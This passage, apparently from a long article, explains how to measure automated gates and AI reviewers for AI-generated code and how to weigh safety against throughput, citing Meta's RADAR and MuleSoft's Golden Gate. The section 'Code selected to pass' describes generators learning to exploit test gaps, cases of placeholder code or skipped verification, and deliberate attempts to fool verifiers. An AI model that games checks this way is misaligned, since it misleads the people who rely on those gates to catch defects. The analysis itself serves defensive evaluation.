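With five gates, the share of released code that is defective is about 20 times the share predicted by multiplying the false-pass rates each gate would have on its own. This is because each gate removes the easier defects and leaves the harder ones for the next. The first gate passes 30% of the defects it receives, the second 51% and the fifth 74%, although all five are equally good. A gate's measured false-pass rate can therefore depend on its place in the stack.

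If half of all artifacts are correct and 10% of the defective ones pass every gate, adding more gates cannot raise precision above 91%.

Adding gates can lower precision. In another of Han's examples, each gate passes 67% of correct artifacts on average, but few correct artifacts are almost certain to pass. Precision rises from 69% with one gate to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with 20. By then the stack passes only about 1% of correct artifacts, and the few defective artifacts that can pass nearly every gate make up a growing share of what remains. An added gate raises precision only if it passes a larger share of the correct artifacts that reach it than of the defective ones.

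All these figures come from a mathematical model, and Han tested the methods only on synthetic data. The model also treats gates as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one AI reviewer better than a stack of a static analyser, a test suite and a human.

For repeated runs of one reviewer, a team can estimate the correlation by running it twice on each defective artifact. If it passes 30% on each run and 15.3% on both, the correlation is:

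(0.153 − 0.30²)/(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.3

Two runs aren't enough to find the ceiling on precision. In Han's simulations, fifty runs were enough to distinguish defects that always pass from defects that pass 97% of the time, but five were not. Only the first kind limits precision, to 91%.

The simplest way to evaluate a stack of different gates is to run every gate on the same labelled artifacts and count how many defective and how many correct ones pass them all. This requires no statistical model. The team should run the later gates on artifacts that an earlier gate has rejected too, because the results show which gates catch defects that the others miss.

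Han recommends gates that use a different kind of evidence or a different model family. A different kind of evidence seems safer. In a study by Kohli that Han cites, nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Majority votes

Some teams release code when most of several AI reviewers approve it. Unlike a rule that every gate must pass, a majority vote can have a higher false-pass rate than a single reviewer. If most of the reviewers wrongly approve an artifact, the vote passes it, even though a single reviewer might have rejected it.

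Iyengar tested this with eight AI judges on maths and science questions. On the maths questions, using a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Precision fell because wrong acceptances grew by a larger factor than correct ones, but the share of questions answered correctly barely changed.

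On the science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 points. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates was too high, at ten points, because it left out how those rates varied with the difficulty of the question. These weren't coding tasks, but a team with labelled artifacts can run the same test on code reviewers.

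### Code selected to pass

Training a generator to pass a known gate rewards any code that passes, including code that is wrong. An invented example shows how much this can change the gate's rates without any change to the gate. On some set of tasks, 2% of a generator's programs are correct, 1% are defective but exploit a gap in the tests, and 97% are defective and fail. Suppose that training eliminates everything the gate rejects and keeps the rest in proportion:

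| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 2% | 67% |
| Defective, passes | 1% | 33% |
| Defective, rejected | 97% | 0% |
| False-pass rate | 1% | 100% |
| Precision | 67% | 67% |
| Escape rate | 1% | 33% |

The generator has improved a great deal, but the gate no longer stops any of its defects. The result is worse on a task where the generator never writes a correct program, because every rewarded program is defective.

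Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect gates may learn to exploit them. They also point out that developers often build training data by keeping only solutions that pass, so false passes become examples for the next model to copy. They didn't test either effect.

Prompts can create similar pressure without training. If a prompt includes the gate's tests, or each retry includes the gate's feedback, the generator can fit its code to the checks instead of the task. This may have happened when Shen and colleagues had models translate scientific programs. Nearly half of the 117 escapes contained placeholder code or skipped their own verification. The counts don't show that any model meant to cheat, or that the gate's feedback caused the shortcuts.

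A golden suite of ordinary mistakes will understate this risk. In tests by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers passed deliberate attempts to fool them about twice as often as ordinary mistakes. The team running the gate also needs some checks that the generator never trains on or sees in a prompt.

### When to measure again

Iyengar recommends measuring a gate again whenever the generator changes, and Cho and Sun recommend rebuilding their pool of failures when the generator, the scoring method or the tasks change. Several other events can also make old rates misleading:

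| Event | What may change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New generator or model version | Kinds of defects and share of correct code | All rates, on the new generator's output |
| Training on the gate's verdicts | Defects shift towards the gate's blind spots | False-pass rate, with checks kept out of training |
| New prompt, or more feedback from the gate | How attempts depend on earlier rejections | The whole retry loop |
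| Higher retry limit | Chance of a false pass on each task | Defective releases per task |
| New test, cutoff or AI reviewer | The gate's own errors | Recall and false-pass rate, on the same artifacts as before |
| Gate added or removed | Overlap between gates | The whole stack, on the same artifacts |
| New kind of task or programming language | Both the code and the gate's errors | All rates, on the new tasks |

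Some of these changes happen without the team's knowledge, such as when a provider updates the model behind an AI reviewer. A change in the share of submissions that pass can be a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the example gate's pass share rises from 73% to 80%. The generator may have improved, so that 88% of its code is now correct instead of 80%. Or the code may be no better, and the gate's false-pass rate may have risen from 5% to 40%. The team has to label some artifacts to find out which happened.

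A small sample can reveal a large increase in the false-pass rate. If the rate were still 5%, the chance that six or more of 30 independent defective artifacts would pass would be about 0.3%, so six passes would be strong evidence that the rate had risen.

Finding those 30 artifacts becomes harder as the generator improves. If 2% of its submissions are defective, a team has to label about 1,500 to find 30 defects, and about 15,000 to find the 299 needed to support a claim of "under 1%". The team can find defects faster by using tasks that the generator often fails, but the result then describes the gate's performance on those tasks rather than on ordinary work.

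## Should safety metrics outrank throughput metrics?

The false-pass rate, precision and escape rate are safety metrics, because they measure defective code getting through. Recall, abstention rate and time to verdict are throughput metrics, because they measure how much correct code gets through and how fast. The safer of two gates often releases less code, so a team has to decide how much output to give up for safety.

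The case for putting safety first has four premises:

1. An escaped defect usually costs more than a correct artifact that the gate blocks.
2. Teams notice escapes later than wrong rejections and find them harder to reverse.
3. A generator can often replace rejected code cheaply.
4. Output is easier to see than harm, so a team rewarded for output will loosen its gate.

These arguments hold only for some code. Even together, they justify trading some output for safety but don't establish how much.

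### What an escape costs

In 2026, a software code error took down Amazon's shopping website and app for nearly six hours, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Customers couldn't complete orders. Amazon then told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Blocking a patch would rarely cost a retailer as much as that outage. But PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that Amazon linked AI tools to only some of the incidents it was reviewing, and neither article says that AI wrote the code that caused this outage.

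News of outages also can't show how much time a typical escape takes to fix, because nobody reports a bug that took ten minutes. Suppose 99 of every 100 escapes take an hour to repair and the other one takes 1,000 hours. The average is about 11 hours. If a wrongly blocked artifact takes ten minutes to resolve, the average escape takes about 66 times as long. Without the one disaster, it takes only six times as long. The size of the gap can therefore depend on events too rare for most teams to measure.

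Wrongly rejecting a change can do more harm than wrongly passing one when the change is a patch for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The flawed code stays in use until the patch passes, so every hour of delay may do as much harm as a serious defect that gets through the gate.

### Late discovery

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an escape at Microsoft. In July 2026, the company released a fix for servers that handle traffic to Microsoft 365. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use worldwide for over three months before the bug surfaced in a November outage. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved in the outage. The case still shows that an escape can take months to surface, and that a team can't safely exempt fixes from its gate just because delaying a fix can do harm.

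Finding a defect late matters less where a team can limit and undo the damage. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that Meta releases changes in stages, monitors them afterwards and can roll them back quickly. That makes a mislabelled button easy to correct. A rollback helps much less with deleted records or leaked passwords, so the harm from an escaped defect depends heavily on what the code can access or change.

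### Regenerating rejected code

A new attempt can take very little time and money. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a median of 48.3 seconds for one AI agent turn, plus the cost of the tokens. If a gate rejects a correct artifact because of some quirk in it, another attempt may pass within a minute.

More attempts don't help if the gate rejects every correct solution. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifiers for its own benchmark of coding agents. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made one accept incorrect work. Some verifiers had thresholds that no solution could reach. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. A team that makes the same mistake will keep generating new attempts instead of repairing the gate.

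The test suites in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* often had a similar fault. Limiting fruitless retries reduces the waste. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their system with a simulated worker that made no progress, the system stopped after three attempts instead of ten. But it still had no code to release, so a person would have had to step in. A false rejection then takes up a developer's time rather than 48 seconds of computing.

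### Rewards for output

Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November 2026 the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. The change suggests that Amazon saw a problem with rewarding AI use. It doesn't show that the target led anyone to loosen a check, and the target measured tool use rather than released code.

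It is still plausible that rewarding output makes gates more lenient, because developers notice a wrongly blocked change at once and complain, while a defect that gets through stays unnoticed until it causes trouble. Some gates do lean heavily towards passing code. Li and colleagues found that each validator in their audit passed between 120 and 233 of 268 defective AI-generated GPU kernels and rejected at most 12 of 96 correct ones. The audit does not link this leniency to rewards for output.

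Other gates reject too much correct code. The verifiers that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Yin and colleagues passed only about 7% of defective solutions but rejected about a third of the correct ones. Making every gate stricter would help with the kernel validators but make many of Astra's verifiers even less useful.

### Choosing between two gates

Suppose a team can choose between two gates for the 1,000 artifacts in the earlier example, of which 800 are correct and 200 defective. Gate A has 90% recall and a 5% false-pass rate, while Gate B has 70% recall and a 1% false-pass rate.

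| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct artifacts passed | 720 | 560 |
| Correct artifacts withheld | 80 | 240 |
| Defective artifacts passed | 10 | 2 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 99.6% |

B prevents eight escapes and withholds 160 more correct artifacts. It is better on every safety metric and worse on recall, so the choice depends on the rule the team applies.

One rule is to minimise expected cost. Let E be the cost of an escape and W the cost of withholding a correct artifact. With p, r and f again standing for the correct share, recall and the false-pass rate, the average cost per submission is:

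(1 − p)fE + p(1 − r)W

For the 1,000 artifacts, A costs 10E + 80W and B costs 2E + 240W. B is cheaper if 8E is more than 160W, which means that an escape must cost over 20 times as much as a withheld correct artifact. Adding two extreme gates to the comparison gives the cheapest choice at every cost ratio:

| Cost of an escape ÷ cost of withholding a correct artifact | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---|
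| Below 0.42 | Pass everything |
| 0.42 to 20 | Gate A |
| 20 to 280 | Gate B |
| Above 280 | Reject everything |

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a study of how manufacturers approve production processes, uses the same ratio as a setting. As the ratio rises, its rule approves fewer bad processes and also fewer good ones. (Chow's rule uses such costs to decide on a single artifact, whereas here they decide between whole gates.)

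The break-even point of 20 depends on the generator as well as the gates:

break-even ratio = p/(1 − p) × (difference in recall)/(difference in false-pass rate)

With 80% of artifacts correct, this is 4 × 0.20/0.04 = 20. If 98% were correct, it would be 245, because B would have far fewer defects to catch and more correct artifacts to withhold. If only 40% were correct, it would be 3.3. A better generator therefore weakens the case for the stricter gate if both gates' rates stay the same. Those rates may change if the remaining defects are subtler.

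The break-even ratio is also uncertain. If B rejects every defect that A rejects, it rejects eight more of the 200 defective artifacts, a difference with a Wilson interval of 2.0–7.7%. The break-even ratio could then be from about 10 to 39, even if the team knew the recall of both gates exactly. A team that puts its cost ratio at 25 doesn't have enough data to choose between the gates on cost.

### Capping the risk first

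Another rule is to cap the false-pass rate and choose the gate with the highest recall among those that meet the cap. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, developed for statistical tests in 1933. With a cap of 5%, the team chooses A. At 2% it chooses B, and at 0.5% it can use neither.

For a gate that scores artifacts, Neyman and Pearson also worked out how to get the highest recall under a cap on the false-pass rate. The team divides the share of correct artifacts with a given score by the share of defective artifacts with that score, and passes the artifacts with the highest ratios first. For the invented AI reviewer, 60% of correct artifacts and 1% of defective ones scored 95 or more, a ratio of 60. For scores of 80–94, the shares were 30% and 4%, a ratio of 7.5. Under a cap of 3%, the team passes everything from 95 up, which uses one percentage point of the cap. The next group would use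 four points and only two remain, so the optimal rule passes a random half of it, for a total recall of 75%. In practice, a team would do better to check that group further than to pass half of it at random.

A cap doesn't require the team to estimate the harm from an escape, which is an advantage when that estimate depends mostly on rare disasters. It also helps with the worry about rewards. A team under pressure to release more can argue that escapes do little harm, and an expected-cost calculation will then favour the lenient gate. The team would find it harder to dispute a cap that someone else set in advance.

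A cap still implies a cost ratio, and sometimes an absurd one. Under a 2% cap, a team would choose a gate with a 1.9% false-pass rate and 40% recall over one with a 2.1% false-pass rate and 95% recall. On the 1,000 artifacts, that choice withholds 440 more correct artifacts to prevent 0.4 escapes. A team should therefore look at the gates just above its cap before ruling them out.

The choice of gate also depends on whether the cap applies to the estimate or to its upper limit. With 200 defective artifacts, the Wilson upper limit is 9.0% for A and 3.6% for B. A meets a 5% cap on the estimate, but only B meets a 5% cap on the upper limit.

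A team can instead cap the escape rate, which also depends on how often the generator produces defective code. A cap of 0.5% rules out A when 20% of submissions are defective, because A's escape rate is then 1%. If only 2% were defective, A's escape rate would be 0.1%, and the team could use A. However, a fixed escape rate allows more escapes as output grows. Adams and colleagues report that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year. At a constant escape rate, escapes per developer would also rise 51%. A team that cares about total harm can cap the number of escapes per month.

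### Always preferring the safer gate

Some people would go further and choose the safer gate however much output it loses. Anyone who followed this rule literally would choose a gate that rejects everything, because any gate that lets a defect through is less safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate that rejects everything "worthless", but they consider one that accepts everything worse because it certifies broken work as done.

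People who say "safety first" usually mean that an escape does great harm or that some level of risk is unacceptable, rather than the literal rule, and a team can put a number on either. In the example, rejecting everything does the least total harm only if an escape is more than 280 times as harmful as withholding a correct artifact. Above that ratio, the team shouldn't release the generator's code based on either gate.

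The four premises support a strict cap or a high cost ratio for code that could do serious, lasting damage, but not an unlimited preference for safety, because withholding code always does some harm and occasionally a great deal.

### False alarms and bypassed gates

A gate that looks safer on a golden suite can be less safe in use if people start to ignore or bypass it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which discusses the AI reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They expect users to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, so they chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They count a flagged bug as the positive result, so they describe this choice as preferring precision to recall, and it means accepting a higher false-pass rate.

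They judge a comment by whether its expected benefit outweighs its costs. Let q be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost saved by catching the bug, V the cost of checking the comment and F the extra damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if:

qS − V − (1 − q)F > 0, or q > (V + F)/(S + F)

Suppose checking a report counts as 1 unit of harm and a false alarm adds 2 more. A bug that would do 20 units of harm is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least 14% sure it is real, while a bug that would do only 2 units is worth reporting at 75%. The formula therefore supports leaving out minor problems the reviewer doubts, but reporting a serious bug even when the reviewer thinks it is probably not there.

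In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex. The other comments weren't all false alarms, since an author may ignore a correct one or put it off. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz recalls spending an hour on a comment that had seemed wrong and finding that the reviewer was right. OpenAI's account doesn't compare this reviewer with a noisier one, so it doesn't measure how often the quieter setting stops developers from bypassing the reviewer.

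Cazalet's *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code* gives a similar reason for caution. MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce, uses a system called Golden Gate to examine pull requests with AI checks called skills, some of which can block a merge. A new skill starts as advisory only. Before it can block merges, it must run on at least five repositories, have a sample of its findings independently audited and reach 95% precision, meaning that 95% of its findings are correct. One skill reached only 45% on 75 pull requests because it repeatedly flagged routine maintenance as a system-wide risk, so the team never released it to developers.

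Over one 30-day period, developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of Golden Gate's findings as false. This is encouraging, although developers may ignore a wrong finding without rejecting it. The 95% precision requirement doesn't measure the false-pass rate, so a skill that reports one obvious vulnerability and misses 99 others would have perfect precision. The team also measures precision only on findings that recur in most of at least three runs. If a skill runs only once on each live pull request, it may raise more false alarms than it did in testing.

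Even a little bypassing can cancel the advantage of a stricter gate. Suppose that developers never bypass gate A but get a share b of all submissions past gate B without a check. If those submissions are typical, B's effective false-pass rate is:

b + (1 − b) × 1%

This reaches A's 5% when b is about 4%. If developers bypass B more often than that, more defective code will reach users with B than with A, and the golden suite won't reveal it.

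### Overloaded reviewers

A stricter gate can also overwhelm the people who handle the changes it withholds. Adams and colleagues report that, at Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports a warning from Amazon's top security engineer that human review breaks down under repetition.

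In the example, A withholds 270 artifacts and B withholds 438. About 30% of those from A are correct, compared with 55% of those from B, so B's reviewers have more to read and less reason to be suspicious. If people review everything the gate withholds and A's reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the defective artifacts, A has about 19.5 escapes in total, including the gate's own false passes. If the heavier load led B's reviewers to approve 9% instead of 5%, B's total would be 19.8, so a small loss of attention would cancel the benefit of the stricter gate.

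*HALLMARK*, the study of tools that detect invented citations, gives conditions for favouring either error. They depend on how common fakes are, how much worse a missed fake is than a false alarm, and how many flags reviewers can check. Two of its verifiers show how these interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of fake citations and 5.0% of real ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% and 15.4%. With those rates, 1,000 citations would give:

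| Share of citations that are fake | Extra fakes caught by Opus | Extra false alarms from Opus | False alarms per extra fake caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 8.6 | 102 | 12 |
| 20% | 86 | 83 | 1 |

If 2% of cases are fakes, Opus is the better choice only if missing a fake is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% are fakes, missing one only needs to be about as bad as a false alarm.

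These ratios assume that reviewers check every flag. At the 2% share, Gemini would raise about 58 flags, including 9 or 10 fakes, and Opus would raise 169, including 18. If reviewers had time for only 60 flags and picked them at random, they would find about six fakes with Opus, fewer than with Gemini. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends verifiers with few false alarms where fakes are rare and reviewers are scarce. It recommends verifiers that catch more fakes where fakes are common, where a miss would have serious consequences, or where later human review can absorb the false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to any gate whose rejections go to people, including code gates, though these differ from citation checkers in many ways.

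### Advisory reviewers and blocking gates

An advisory reviewer and a blocking gate usually need different settings because their verdicts have different consequences. A false alarm from either takes up a few minutes of a developer's time, but one from a blocking gate also delays the release, which is why Golden Gate's skills need stronger evidence before they can block. When an advisory reviewer finds nothing, somebody or something else still has to approve the code. A blocking gate may be the last check before code goes into use, which is a reason to require a lower false-pass rate from it.

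These pressures conflict only if people have to deal with the rejections. False alarms wear developers down but have no such effect on an AI generator, so a gate that returns rejected code to its generator can be stricter than one that interrupts a developer. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction. In the automated checks used to train a code generator, they accept oversensitivity to catch as many mistakes as possible, but for the reviewer that people see, they put avoiding false alarms first. They also warn that a generator trained too hard to satisfy such checks may write overly cautious or stylised code. False rejections still use up attempts, and an oversensitive gate may never accept anything.

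An advisory reviewer can become a gate in practice. Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer and could come to assume that code it approves is safe to deploy. If developers skip their own checks whenever the reviewer finds nothing, its false-pass rate matters as much as a blocking gate's.

Overrides help with urgent cases such as the blocked security fix. Golden Gate, for example, lets developers and repository owners bypass a misbehaving skill. But an override creates a second way to release code, so it can only raise the false-pass rate of the whole system. Similarly, Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who fools an AI judge can get defective code past an ordinary gate if either approval is enough, but not if both are required. A team that allows overrides should therefore log them and count any defects they let through as escapes.

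### Limits that vary with the risk of the change

A single setting is wasteful when some escapes cost far more than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 artifacts handle payments, where an escape costs 200 times as much as a withheld correct artifact, and that an escape from the other 900 costs five times as much. If both groups have the same share of defects, the total costs, in units of one withheld correct artifact, are:

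| Policy | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Gate A for everything | 325 |
| Gate B for everything | 289 |
| Gate B for payments, gate A for the rest | 181 |

The average escape causes a loss of 24.5 units, so a team that looked only at the average would choose B for everything. It would then withhold 144 more correct artifacts than under the mixed policy, nearly all to prevent escapes that cause little loss.

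Meta's RADAR, the system that Adams and colleagues describe, sets limits of this kind. It decides which code changes can go into use without waiting for human review. A machine-learning model ranks each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident, and the limit depends on who or what wrote the change:

| Source of the change | Default limit on risk |
|---|---|
| Human author | Safest 5% of changes |
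| AI tool without special approval | Safest 20% |
| AI tool with an approved set of instructions and a good record | Safest 50% |
| Fixed, rule-based transformation that engineers have already approved | No separate limit |

The limit is tightest for human authors, who may change anything, and looser for AI tools that do narrow, repetitive jobs such as removing unused code.

RADAR has other checks besides the risk limit. It excludes open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting rules. An AI reviewer must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk in any part of the change. Changes by bots then wait a set period before release, during which a person can still reject them. Any change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer.

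Each set of instructions for Meta's AI coding tool must also have a 60-day record with no production incidents. That can be weak evidence, since by the rule of three, 300 changes without an incident show only that the incident rate is probably below 1%. RADAR limits how many changes each set of instructions can release per day, with limits ranging from ten to 2,000. At a 1% incident rate, the lowest limit would allow an average of one incident every ten days and the highest would allow 20 a day, so a low limit is valuable while the record is short.

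Adams and colleagues write that "Safety is an explicit constraint", and RADAR resembles the Neyman–Pearson approach in limiting risk before raising output. But its main limit is a risk percentile, so if every change at Meta became twice as risky, the safest 50% would still qualify. A cap on incidents or on the false-pass rate would automatically let fewer changes through.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. Much of that gap may exist because the changes were selected for low risk. The paper gives an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would have less than a tenth of the flagged changes' incident rate before anyone reviewed them.

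Meta later relaxed one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this raised output without making releases less safe. It gives an approval rate of 60.31% after the limit was relaxed but none from before. The revert and incident figures cover all the changes RADAR reviewed and aren't split by period, so incidents could have become more common under the looser limit without showing up in the published totals.
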